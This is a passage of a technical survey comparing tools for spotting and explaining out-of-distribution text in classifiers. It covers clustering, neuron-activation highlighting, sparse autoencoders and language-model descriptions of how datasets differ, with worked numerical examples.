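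Researchers who study OOD intent discovery, the automatic grouping of requests with unknown purposes, routinely make such comparisons. *Watch the Neighbors* (2022), for example, treated between 10% and 30% of the 77 purposes in a set of banking questions as unknown and compared the resulting clusters with the true purposes. Song and colleagues report no comparable figure for DeepLens, although some of their test data had suitable labels. Their evidence is how well people did using the whole system.

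### Clusters depend on the classifier's features

K-means can separate two types of text only if their hidden features differ. DeepLens takes these features from the monitored classifier, whose training favours features that help it choose a label. With a sentiment classifier, k-means may therefore produce one cluster of praise and one of complaints, each containing reviews of restaurants, dentists and garages. The word clouds might then show "great" and "terrible" but no words that identify the type of business.

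*Analysis of Utterance Embeddings and Clustering Methods Related to Intent Induction* (2022) shows how much the choice of features affects clustering. It compares K-means clusters of the same dialogue texts, made with embeddings from different models, with the speakers' known purposes. Accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 60.2%. The least accurate embeddings led to six clusters and the most accurate to 26.

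A developer could instead cluster embeddings from a general language model. These would probably separate restaurants from garages better, but they would not show which texts have similar hidden features in the monitored classifier. That is useful to know because such texts tend to get the same label. Trying both methods on a few thousand texts takes little compute.

### Frequent words can be uninformative

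Even a clean cluster can be hard to name from its most frequent words. One person who tried DeepLens told Song and colleagues that "meaning-less high-frequency words" could be distracting. Removing words such as "the" doesn't solve this, because every collection has its own common words. In reviews, "good", "time" and "place" may be among the ten most frequent words of every cluster.

Ranking words by the ratio of their frequency inside the cluster to their frequency elsewhere works better than ranking them by frequency alone. Suppose "good" makes up 100 of every 10,000 words both inside and outside a cluster of garage reviews, while "brakes" makes up 30 inside it and 1 outside. "Good" is the more frequent word in the cluster, but "brakes" ranks higher by ratio because it scores 30 and "good" scores 1. A misspelling that occurs once in the cluster and nowhere else can also rank first by ratio,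 but requiring a minimum number of occurrences removes most of these.

The cause of some clusters can't be found from the words in their texts. *Texture* (2025) describes a general-purpose tool for exploring texts together with any attributes a developer attaches to them. If the attributes included source and date, a developer might notice that all the texts in a cluster came from one website and started arriving on a particular day.

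### Missed texts and large collections

By default, the Cluster View shows only flagged texts. If 100 sports articles arrive and the detector flags 60, the plot shows 60 points, so the new subject looks smaller than it is. Articles about video games might not appear at all if Alice's classifier confidently labels them as information technology.

The clustering step could help here, because Song and colleagues apply it to all the new texts. Once Alice finds the sports cluster, she can check the list of unflagged texts for others in that cluster. The video game articles are harder to find, because no flagged texts lead her to them. She would have to look through clusters with few or no flagged texts, or read a random sample of texts that the detector accepted.

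Song and colleagues showed that DeepLens can handle 1,000 to 4,500 texts. They expect the points in the scatter plot to overlap if there are millions of texts, and suggest a plot that groups clusters into larger ones. The silhouette score would also become hard to compute, because it uses the distance between every pair of texts. There are about 10 million distances for 4,500 texts and 500 billion for a million, and DeepLens computes the score for up to 200 values of K.

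A developer with a larger collection could cluster a random sample. A sample of 4,500 texts would contain about 45 examples of a type that makes up 1% of the collection, but it would have about a 64% chance of missing a type that makes up only one text in 10,000.

### OoDAnalyzer and the training images

DeepLens takes several of its ideas from *OoDAnalyzer*, a tool for images that Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) designed with two machine learning experts and two doctors. The experts had spent weeks trying to find out why a classifier confused cats with dogs. It did so because all the cats in the training data were light-coloured and all the dogs were dark.

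OoDAnalyzer averages the probabilities from 30 classifiers, built by combining ten kinds of image features with three settings of a simple classification method. An image gets a high OOD score if the average is spread evenly over the classes. This can happen even when each classifier is confident, as long as they disagree. With light dogs and dark cats as OOD images, the method reached an AUROC of 81.1%, compared with 65.2% for an established method that combines five neural networks.

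OoDAnalyzer arranges the images in a grid instead of a scatter plot. It first uses t-SNE to draw a map on which similar images are close together, then moves each image to its own grid cell, keeping the total distance moved small. Finding the best arrangement of 2,025 images took between 2.9 and 4.9 seconds, which is slow for someone who keeps zooming in. Limiting the search to the 100 nearest cells for each image reduced the time to about 0.6 seconds, and the result looked almost the same.

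In OoDAnalyzer, users can put the training images next to the new ones or show both in the same grid. An expert who saw huskies mislabeled as wolves could look up the nearest training images and find that they included very few huskies. DeepLens offers less support for comparing new texts with training texts. It clusters only the new texts, and its list of in-distribution (ID) texts appears to consist of new texts that the detector accepted.

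Chen and colleagues tested whether such findings improve a classifier. They had an expert use the tool to explore a classifier of five kinds of animals, then added the missing images to the training data in four steps.

| Training images added | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 79.56% |
| 44 dark cats and 48 light dogs | 84.01% |
| 51 cartoon images | 85.58% |
| 400 huskies | 88.23% |
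| 400 tabby cats | 89.12% |

They didn't compare these gains with the effect of adding the same number of randomly chosen images, and any extra training data may help. Still, the first 92 images made up only about 1.5% of the training set and raised accuracy by more than four points. So few random images would be unlikely to do as much.

The doctors used the tool on eye scans and found a group of in-distribution images with high OOD scores. Three of the 16 nearest training images had the wrong label, so a developer who finds a strange cluster should also check the labels of similar training examples.

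### SemLa and words without clusters

Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets*, object to forming clusters first and looking for keywords afterwards. They argue that this imposes an extra assumption on the data, because someone has to choose the number or density of the clusters. SemLa, their tool for classifiers with many similar classes, instead looks for words that occur in only one part of a map.

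SemLa uses t-SNE or a similar method to place the texts on a two-dimensional map. For each word, it finds the area that encloses all the texts containing that word. If the word is frequent enough and the area is small enough, SemLa prints the word at the centre of the area. Words that are common everywhere, such as "good" in reviews, cover too large an area to be printed. When a user zooms in, SemLa repeats the calculation for the visible texts, and more specific words appear.

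This would help with the cluster of restaurants and garages, because "menu" could appear on one side and "brakes" on the other even if no boundary separated them. But SemLa still requires some prior choices, since the map depends on the settings of t-SNE and the words depend on limits for frequency and area.

In one case study, a classifier of requests to a dialogue system mistook questions about vaccines for requests to cancel a reservation. The mislabeled questions all contained "Cuba". None of the cancellation requests did, but some named other countries, such as Spain and Mexico. SemLa revealed this connection by grouping related words into concepts.

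Battogtokh and colleagues also examined a classifier of banking questions and found that it relied too much on the word "card" when choosing one of the classes. Further training on examples selected to correct this raised accuracy from 88.67% to 88.90%, or about seven more correct answers on 3,080 test questions. Adding examples that were not selected by the word "card" gave about three more correct answers than the original classifier. The difference of four questions is too small to prove much, although the selected examples also removed all the confusions they were meant to fix.

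The six language-processing experts who evaluated SemLa liked it, but their interviews and ratings don't show whether it helped them find more problems. SemLa also wasn't built to detect OOD text, so a developer would have to add an OOD score to its map.

### InfEmbed and errors with the same cause

A developer who wants to fix a classifier may care more about what causes its errors than about the topic of the misclassified texts. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) look for error slices, groups of inputs on which a model does worse than average. They want the errors in each slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and they look for that reason in the training data.

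InfEmbed builds on a measure called influence. The influence of a training example on a test example is how much the test example's loss would change if the model were retrained without the training example. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so InfEmbed estimates the influences from the model's gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes in the model. It summarizes the influences on each test example in a vector of about 100 numbers, then groups these vectors with K-means.

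A simplified version that considers only the classifier's last layer shows what brings two texts together. Their similarity is:

similarity = [(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

Here x is a text's hidden features, p is its predicted probabilities, and y is its true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Symbols with a prime belong to the other text, and each dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose two business articles have similar hidden features, with x · x′ = 1, and the classifier gives both a probability of 0.1 for business and 0.9 for world news. For each article, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), so their similarity is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. If the classifier had labeled one correctly, with a probability of 0.9 for business, the similarity would be 0.18. DeepLens would not distinguish the two cases if the hidden features were the same.

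Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a BERT classifier that sorts news into four classes and had made 475 errors on 7,600 test articles. InfEmbed grouped the articles into 25 clusters, nine of which had at least ten articles and an accuracy of 10% or less. Together, these nine clusters contained 452 articles, of which the classifier had labeled only 3% correctly, so they included nearly all of its errors. The method uses the true labels and the predictions to form the groups, which makes this result less surprising.

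The contents of the groups were more informative. One group consisted of 45 business articles that the classifier had labeled world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another had 139 articles, most of which were labeled science and technology in the dataset but business by the classifier. Many were about technology companies, so the dataset's labels may have been wrong.

InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most increased the loss on a group. The developer still has to work out what those examples have in common.

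InfEmbed is less useful on newly arrived text because it needs true labels. Someone would first have to label the texts, and if they belong to an unseen class, none of the classifier's existing labels is correct. DeepLens needs no labels for new texts, so a developer can use it first to find out what has arrived. Once the developer has labeled a sample of those texts, InfEmbed can help explain why the classifier gets some of them wrong.

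## Highlighting words through neuron activations

DeepLens chooses which words to highlight in a text using neuron activations, which are the output values of the units inside a neural network for a given token. Song and colleagues describe four steps:

1. DeepLens runs one text through BERT and records the activations for every token.
2. It sorts the tokens into ten overlapping groups according to which neurons they activate together.
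3. It drops any group that contains a stop word, such as "the", or a special token, such as a punctuation mark.
4. It highlights the ten words with the highest values in each remaining group.

Each group has its own colour, and a darker shade means a higher value. Small line charts beside the text show where each group's words occur.

### Which activations DeepLens uses

DeepLens gets the activations and the grouping from *Ecco*, an open-source library for examining language models (Alammar, 2021). Ecco records activations from the feed-forward part of each layer, which usually holds about two thirds of the layer's parameters. In BERT, this part has 3,072 neurons in each of the 12 layers, or 36,864 in total, so a text of 200 tokens produces about 7.4 million activations.

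BERT computes these values with a function called GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into values between about −0.17 and 0. The grouping method accepts only values of zero or more, so Ecco first sets every negative activation to zero, as the source code in its *NMF* documentation shows. This loses little information with BERT, but many newer language models use gated activation functions, which can produce large negative values, and the same step could discard useful information.

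### Non-negative matrix factorization

The grouping method is called non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). It approximates a table of activations, A, by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ WH

A has one row per token and one column per neuron. W has one row per token and one column per group of neurons, called a factor, and its values show how strongly each token belongs to each factor. H has one row per factor and one column per neuron, and its values show which neurons make up each factor. The algorithm fills W and H with random values, then adjusts them to make the squared differences between A and WH as small as it can while keeping every value at or above zero. With ten factors, W and H together hold about 370,000 numbers, compared with 7.4 million activations in A.

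Suppose a model has three neurons and its input is "The striker missed penalties". The table gives invented activations and the values in W for two factors.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| striker | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| missed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| penalties | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In H, factor 1 is (2, 1, 0) and factor 2 is (0, 1, 3). The activations for "striker" are three times factor 1, which is (6, 3, 0). Those for "missed" are the sum of both factors, which is (2, 2, 3). The two small tables reproduce A exactly here, which isn't possible with real activations. DeepLens would drop factor 2 because its strongest token is "The". It would highlight "striker", "penalties" and "missed" from factor 1.

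Because no value is negative, factors can only add to each other, which tends to produce factors that correspond to recognizable parts. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) mentions earlier work in which NMF divided images into parts such as eyes and noses. PCA, which DeepLens uses before clustering, allows negative values, so its components are harder to interpret as parts.

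The values in W can rank words within a factor but not across factors, because doubling factor 1's values in W and halving its values in H would leave the product unchanged. W therefore offers no simple way to tell which group matters most, and DeepLens takes ten words from each. If all ten groups passed the filter, DeepLens could highlight up to 100 words, half of a 200-word text.

The filter is necessary because many factors are unrelated to the text's subject. Alammar factored a model's first-layer activations for a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One factor was active on pronouns, and others were active on the beginning, middle and end of the passage. Word groups like these usually contain common words, so DeepLens would drop most of them. It would also drop a useful group that included "the" along with "striker" and "penalties".

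DeepLens factors each text separately, so the factors in one text don't correspond to those in another. If the green words in one article are about sport, the green words in the next may be about money, or DeepLens may have dropped that group. A developer comparing a flagged article with an accepted one therefore has to compare the words themselves rather than their colors.

### A summary of the text, not of the classifier

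The highlighting step uses the public version of BERT, without fine-tuning. In Song and colleagues' user study, the monitored classifiers were separate BERT models fine-tuned for each task. Highlighting doesn't use the classifier, its training data, or the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Replacing Alice's topic classifier with a sentiment classifier would therefore change the OOD scores but not the highlights.

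The highlights therefore summarize a text but do not explain its score. A summary was enough for Alice to recognize sport as a new subject. But suppose a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews has low confidence on a restaurant review because of the phrase "surprisingly edible". The highlights might be "pasta", "waiter" and "dessert". A developer could easily conclude that the subject of food caused the low confidence, although the classifier may label most restaurant reviews correctly and with high confidence.

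Attribution methods address this problem by tracing a model's output back to the words in its input. Ecco includes one called gradient × input. The gradient for a token describes how the output would respond to a small change in each number of the token's vector. The method multiplies each number in the vector by the matching number in the gradient, then takes the length of the result:

importance of token i = ‖gradient_i × x_i‖

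Suppose the output is the probability of the top class. If "edible" has the vector (1, 2) and the gradient (0.3, −0.4), the products are 0.3 and −0.8, and the vector they form has length 0.85. If "the" has the vector (3, 1) and the gradient (0, 0.1), the length is 0.1, so "edible" mattered more. A length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether "edible" raised or lowered the probability. Adding the products for "edible" gives −0.5, which suggests that the word lowered the probability.

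A developer could apply this method to the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) to see which words influenced the OOD score. In 2021, Ecco supported the method only for models based on GPT-2, so DeepLens would have needed other software for its BERT classifiers.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) object in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* that LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, score tokens without explaining why they matter. Attribution is also limited when a text gets a low MSP because it lacks the words the classifier relies on, since no method can highlight absent words. A general summary is often more useful for naming a new subject. If a classifier trained only on technology and science receives a hockey report, attribution might highlight "power", which could suggest either class, but not "goalkeeper".

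### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

It would be simpler to skip the factorization and look up what each active neuron stands for. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the same public BERT model as DeepLens. They took four collections of sentences and, for each neuron in a sample, read the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most.

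Neuron 221 in the last layer responded to different patterns in different collections. Its top sentences among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag. Anyone who had seen only the Quora questions would have concluded that the neuron responded to questions about songs. On average, Bolukbasi and colleagues found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

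Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences was also weak evidence that the neuron represented anything in particular. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 82% of those for random directions, which combine all the neurons with arbitrary weights. They saw one in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a neuron's top sentences differ from one collection to another.

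This is a serious problem for studying OOD text, because a meaning that a developer worked out from the training texts may not hold for texts from a different collection. The experiment applies to DeepLens only indirectly, since it used the 768 outputs of BERT's last layer rather than the feed-forward neurons that Ecco records. DeepLens also doesn't give neurons fixed meanings, because it groups words anew for each text.

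### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept involves several neurons and each neuron takes part in several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small network that re-expresses a vector of activations x as a much longer list of features h, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

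- h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes using many or large features. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a model has two neurons. Sport activates neuron 1, music activates neuron 2, and dates activate both equally. Neuron 1 is then active for both sport and dates, so you can't distinguish them from its value alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn a separate feature for each, with directions (1, 0) for sport, (0, 1) for music and (0.71, 0.71) for dates. To rebuild the activations (2, 2), it could use 2 units of the sport feature and 2 of the music feature, for a total of 4, or 2.83 units of the date feature alone. The sparsity penalty grows with this total, so training favours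 the date feature.

Developers usually have a language model read texts that activate a feature and then describe the feature. Dugan and colleagues test each description by giving it to a language model along with 50 documents and having the model predict how strongly each document activates the feature. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations shows how far a person can trust the description.

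Shafran and colleagues offer an alternative closer to DeepLens. They factor the activations from many texts at once and allow negative values in the table that describes the neurons but not in the one that describes the tokens. To test a factor, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it and then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the factors responded more strongly to the sentences that fit, which was about as good as publicly available SAEs. If DeepLens factored all the flagged texts together in this way, a colour could have the same meaning in every text.

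### SAEfarer

SAEs can also be trained on the monitored classifier itself, so that their features reflect its behaviour more closely than highlights from a generic BERT do. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool built for this purpose. The paper's main example is a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology.

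The classifier represents each token as 768 numbers at the chosen layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns these into 6,144 features and keeps only the eight most active for each token, so it needs no separate sparsity penalty. One feature responds to sports statistics, another to the Nintendo Wii and DS game consoles, and a third to discussion of hostages.

The 6,144 features are too many to inspect one by one, so SAEfarer ranks them by how the classifier labels the articles that activate them. An article activates a feature if at least one of its tokens does. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and the tool scores each feature by the share of its activating articles that have that combination. If 200 articles activate a feature and the classifier labeled 30 of them business when their true label was science and technology, the feature's score for that error is 15%. The user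 can also choose "any" or "different" in place of a label, for example to rank features by their overall error rate.

A feature that is active in only four articles, two of them misclassified, would have an error rate of 50% and rank near the top. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, which helps users spot such cases. For a selected feature, it also shows example snippets, a table of predicted and true labels, and the classifier's average probabilities at different activation levels. Users can enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature.

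The rankings treat weak and strong activations alike, although the weak ones are less reliable. One feature's strongest activations were all about the space shuttle, but its weaker ones included the verb "shuttled" and the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle. Kerrigan and colleagues also point out that the rankings show only correlation, so a feature may be common in misclassified articles without having caused the errors.

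Like InfEmbed, SAEfarer needs true labels to study errors, and it doesn't detect OOD text itself. A developer without true labels could still rank features by predicted label alone. If many new articles that the classifier labeled business activated a feature for recipes, that would be good evidence of an unseen class. This would work only if the SAE had learned such a feature, which is less likely when its training texts don't include recipes.

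### What five doctoral students thought of SAEfarer

Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five doctoral students who researched interpretability and already knew about SAEs. In a two-hour video call, each student completed a tutorial and some practice, had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier, and then gave an interview.

The students generally found the rankings helpful and clear, though the way to sort by error rate could have been more obvious. They gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which corresponds to "good". Individual scores ranged from 70 to 90.

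The students' main doubts were about the features. Some features had no clear meaning, and others didn't respond as expected when students typed in test sentences. One student called SAEfarer a nice tool but said that "it will be limited by the quality of the SAEs", which the student did not think were very good. The short snippets caused part of the trouble, because a feature's response to a word can depend on text outside the snippet. Pasting the snippet into the test box could therefore give a different result.

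The students also wanted to read whole articles. Some found features with high error rates where the classifier's confusion seemed reasonable, but they couldn't tell from a snippet whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. Most wanted to see all the features active in a text, which is closer to what DeepLens shows.

Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying other SAE sizes and newer designs. The pilot had no comparison tool and didn't measure how many real problems the students found, so it shows that specialists can use SAEfarer but not that the tool helps them find more errors.

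### Do the features still work when the text changes?

If sparse autoencoder (SAE) features captured concepts cleanly, a simple classifier built on them should work well on new kinds of text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a language model's activations. It compared SAE probes with logistic regression on the original activations. Each SAE probe used the features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

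For eight tasks, the probes were tested on texts that differed from the training data. Some were translations, some came from harder versions of the task, and some had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best single feature had an AUROC of 99% on English text but only 64% on French. Kantamneni and colleagues then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. It mostly responded to two English words, although it had looked like a feature for living rooms, much as neuron 221 had looked like a neuron for songs.

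They also checked whether irrelevant features caused the drop in performance. A language model ranked each probe's eight features by relevance, and they removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 2.4 percentage points on the living room task and 5.2 points on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so the relevant features must have worked less well on the new text.

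SAE features did help find faults in datasets. In a collection of human and machine-written texts, one feature separated the two classes with an AUROC of 82%, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The machine-written texts were more likely to end with a period, and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same fault with logistic regression by examining which tokens it responded to, but the search is easier with SAE features because they often come with ready-made descriptions.

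Dugan and colleagues got better results on new text. They trained classifiers on documents from 41 language models to recognize machine-written text, then tested them on one collection similar to the training data and three others. The fine-tuned classifier and both SAEs were based on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Classifier | Similar text | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
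|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 99.8 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| SAE features of the original model | 97.1 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| SAE features of the fine-tuned model | 99.5 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 91.7 |

The original model's features did worst on similar text but best on all three other collections. This doesn't contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because the comparison was with a fine-tuned model, not with logistic regression on the original model's activations. As with distance-based detectors, the advantage may come largely from leaving the language model unchanged.

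The last row matters most for a tool like SAEfarer, which takes its features from a fine-tuned classifier. Such features reflect what the classifier has learned, but they share its weaknesses on unfamiliar text. A developer who wants to know why the classifier fails needs these features. An SAE trained on a general language model is probably better for finding out what the new texts are about, and researchers have used such SAEs to compare whole datasets.

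Dugan and colleagues also show how a developer might deal with unclear features. They removed every feature whose description had a correlation of less than 0.7 with its true activations. On the COLING test set, this lowered the AUROC of the original model's features from 94.2% to 88.2%. When they first trained the SAE further on text from the task, AUROC fell only from 95.9% to 95.3%. Training an SAE further on task text can therefore let developers discard unclear features with little loss in AUROC.

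### SAID, a detector for images

SAE features can also provide the OOD score. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) present SAID, a detector that uses SAEs trained on several layers of an image classifier. For each class, SAID stores the average feature values of the training images. It compares a new image's features with the average for the predicted class using cosine similarity. This measure depends on the relative sizes of the features, not their overall strength.

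If the class average is (2, 1, 0), an image with features (4, 2, 0) has a similarity of 1, and an image with features (0, 1, 2) has a similarity of 0.2. SAID averages the similarities over the layers. Subtracting this average from 1 gives an OOD score that is higher for more foreign images.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. SAID's mean AUROC on semantic shifts was 92.4% with a vision transformer, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors. Its lead was only 0.3 points with an older type of network. Using several layers helped because some changes, such as blur or noise, were easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last one.

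A vision-language model also labeled the features, so a user can see which concepts an image activated. These labels match familiar images more often than foreign ones. A mismatch can therefore suggest that an image is foreign, but it also means the labels are less reliable for foreign images, which users most need to understand. Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID only on images and name this as its main limitation.

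## Automatic descriptions of how new text differs

With word clouds, highlights and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, a person still has to work out what a group of texts has in common. A language model can do this instead. It reads some old texts and some new ones, then writes descriptions, such as "mentions food", that should fit the new texts more often than the old ones. Some of these descriptions are wrong, so most methods also check each one against many texts.

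### Proposing and checking

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built an early system of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier learns to tell the two sets of texts apart, which helps the system select typical examples of each.
2. GPT-3 reads five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how they differ. Repeating this with other examples produces 60 descriptions.
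3. A second language model reads 400 random pairs of one old and one new text and judges which text each description fits better.
4. The system outputs the five descriptions with the highest scores.

The score in step 3 is the share of pairs in which the description fits the new text better, with a tie counting as half. Later work uses a simpler score:

score = share of new texts that fit − share of old texts that fit

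If the description "mentions food" is true of 60% of the new texts and 10% of the old ones, its score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A description equally common in both sets scores 0, and one that fits every new text and no old text scores 1.

The pairwise score gives the same ranking. "Mentions food" fits only the new text in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs and only the old text in 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. The other 42% are ties, each counted as half, so the pairwise score is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. This is also the AUROC a developer would get by using the description as a detector.

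Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described one of the classes. For 76% of the datasets, at least one of the system's five descriptions was the same as a human one or close to it. With a smaller GPT-3, the checking step and extra training raised this figure from 7% to 61%.

The system also described shifts between datasets. One description of how SNLI differs from MultiNLI was "describes a picture", which makes sense because SNLI is based on image captions.

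### Adding a goal

Two sets of texts can differ in many ways, and a developer may care about only a few of them. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore included a written goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, in the input to their system, D5 (*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*). D5 uses half of the texts to propose and check descriptions, and reserves the other half for testing the results.

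The first test of D5 used 300 artificial problems, each with a relevant difference and a more obvious irrelevant one. In one example, the goal is to find a difference in topic. One set of texts is mostly about sport and entirely in English, while the other is mostly about art and entirely in French. The correct description is "is sports-related", not "is in English". The table shows how often the top description was correct when GPT-4 proposed the candidates.

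| | With goal | Without goal |
|---|---|---|
| With checking step | 27% | 15% |
| Without checking step | 8% | 5% |

Both additions helped, but the best version was still wrong on almost three quarters of the problems.

D5 also produced 3,296 descriptions for a collection of real problems. Zhong and colleagues selected 21 that were relevant and likely to hold, then paid people to judge them on the reserved texts. Checking these 21 cost about $1,500, and 13 of them held. The success rate for all 3,296 would probably be lower, because the 21 were selected partly for being likely to hold.

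Even the descriptions that held up were weaker than D5's own checking step had suggested. The table shows four of them.

| Texts | Description | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-price airline, compared with Air Canada | Mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Obama's speeches on immigrants, compared with Trump's | Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.35 | 0.16 |
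| Texts that a classifier trained on MultiNLI got wrong and one trained on SNLI got right, compared with the reverse | Has an informal tone | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Happy moments reported by women, compared with men | Mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The human scores are imprecise because each is based on fewer than 200 texts. But all four are lower than the automatic ones, probably because the checking model and the human judges disagreed about which texts fit. A developer should therefore read some of the matching texts before trusting an automatic score.

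### Comparing datasets feature by feature

A language model can propose only differences that it notices in the texts it reads. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use an SAE to check tens of thousands of features in every text. Their toolkit compares two datasets as follows:

1. The language model Llama 3.3 70B reads each text, and an SAE records which of its 65,536 features are active.
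2. For each feature, the toolkit calculates the share of texts in each dataset that activate it, then subtracts one share from the other.
3. A language model writes new labels for up to 200 features with the largest differences.
4. A language model combines these features into at most ten descriptions.

Suppose a feature for recipes is active in 120 of 1,000 new texts and 5 of 1,000 old ones. The difference is 11.5 percentage points, so the feature would probably rank high even if nobody had thought to look for recipes. Like SAEfarer, the toolkit can't find a difference that its SAE has no feature for.

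Jiang and colleagues first tested the toolkit on known differences. They compared films of one genre with other films, and chatbot answers with versions rewritten in another tone. GPT-5 then rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When they just asked GPT-5 to describe the main difference, its descriptions scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. Asking GPT-5 therefore worked better on genres, the test most like the arrival of a new subject.

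The claim that SAEs use fewer tokens than other methods comes from comparisons of language models' answers. In two other methods, a language model listed the differences between answers to the same prompt, then summarized or clustered them. The table shows how many millions of tokens each method used.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarizing | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
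| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Answers with and without an added instruction | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the SAE method finds larger differences than rival methods at one-half to one-eighth of the cost. The savings were largest when comparing many models, because the toolkit could reuse each answer's features. A developer comparing one old dataset with one new one should expect a cost closer to half that of the rival methods. Those methods also relied on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a classifier's old and new texts aren't paired this way.

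### Do the descriptions hold on fresh data?

Jiang and colleagues checked their descriptions on the same answers they had used to generate them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran a stricter test by generating descriptions from two models' answers to 1,000 prompts and checking them on answers to 500 others. They modified both the SAE method and the method based only on language models, and the modified versions did about equally well on the new answers.

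The methods often found the same difference but described it at different levels of abstraction. A newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. The language-model method described this as using tables to organize information, while the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in Markdown. The first description is easier to understand, but the second could be more useful for finding a formatting fault.

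Kempf and colleagues also object to combining everything in one score. They calculate how often a description applies to a pair of answers, called its frequency, and how often it then points to the correct model, called its accuracy. The single score is:

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A description that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. One that applies to every pair but is right only 55% of the time scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The first may reveal a small new class of texts, while the second is barely better than guessing. It is therefore better to report how often a description applies and how often it is right, not just the combined score.

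The descriptions varied in accuracy on the fresh answers. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the description that it gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of pairs but was right in all of them. The description that its answers were shorter applied to 82.6% of pairs and was right in 94.2% of those. For a different fine-tuned model, a description about invented facts was right in only 72.0% of the pairs it applied to.

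That second model had been trained to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method detected this. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption rarely affected the model's answers to their prompts. Checking descriptions against fresh data can expose false ones, but it can't show which differences the method missed.

### Describing drift in a stream

These methods compare two finished sets of texts, but a deployed classifier receives a stream, and its developer may not know when the change began. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a language model to look for changes as texts arrive. The model extracts key phrases, the system groups them into topics, and the model then turns the topics that have changed most into yes/no questions, such as whether a review mentions the price.

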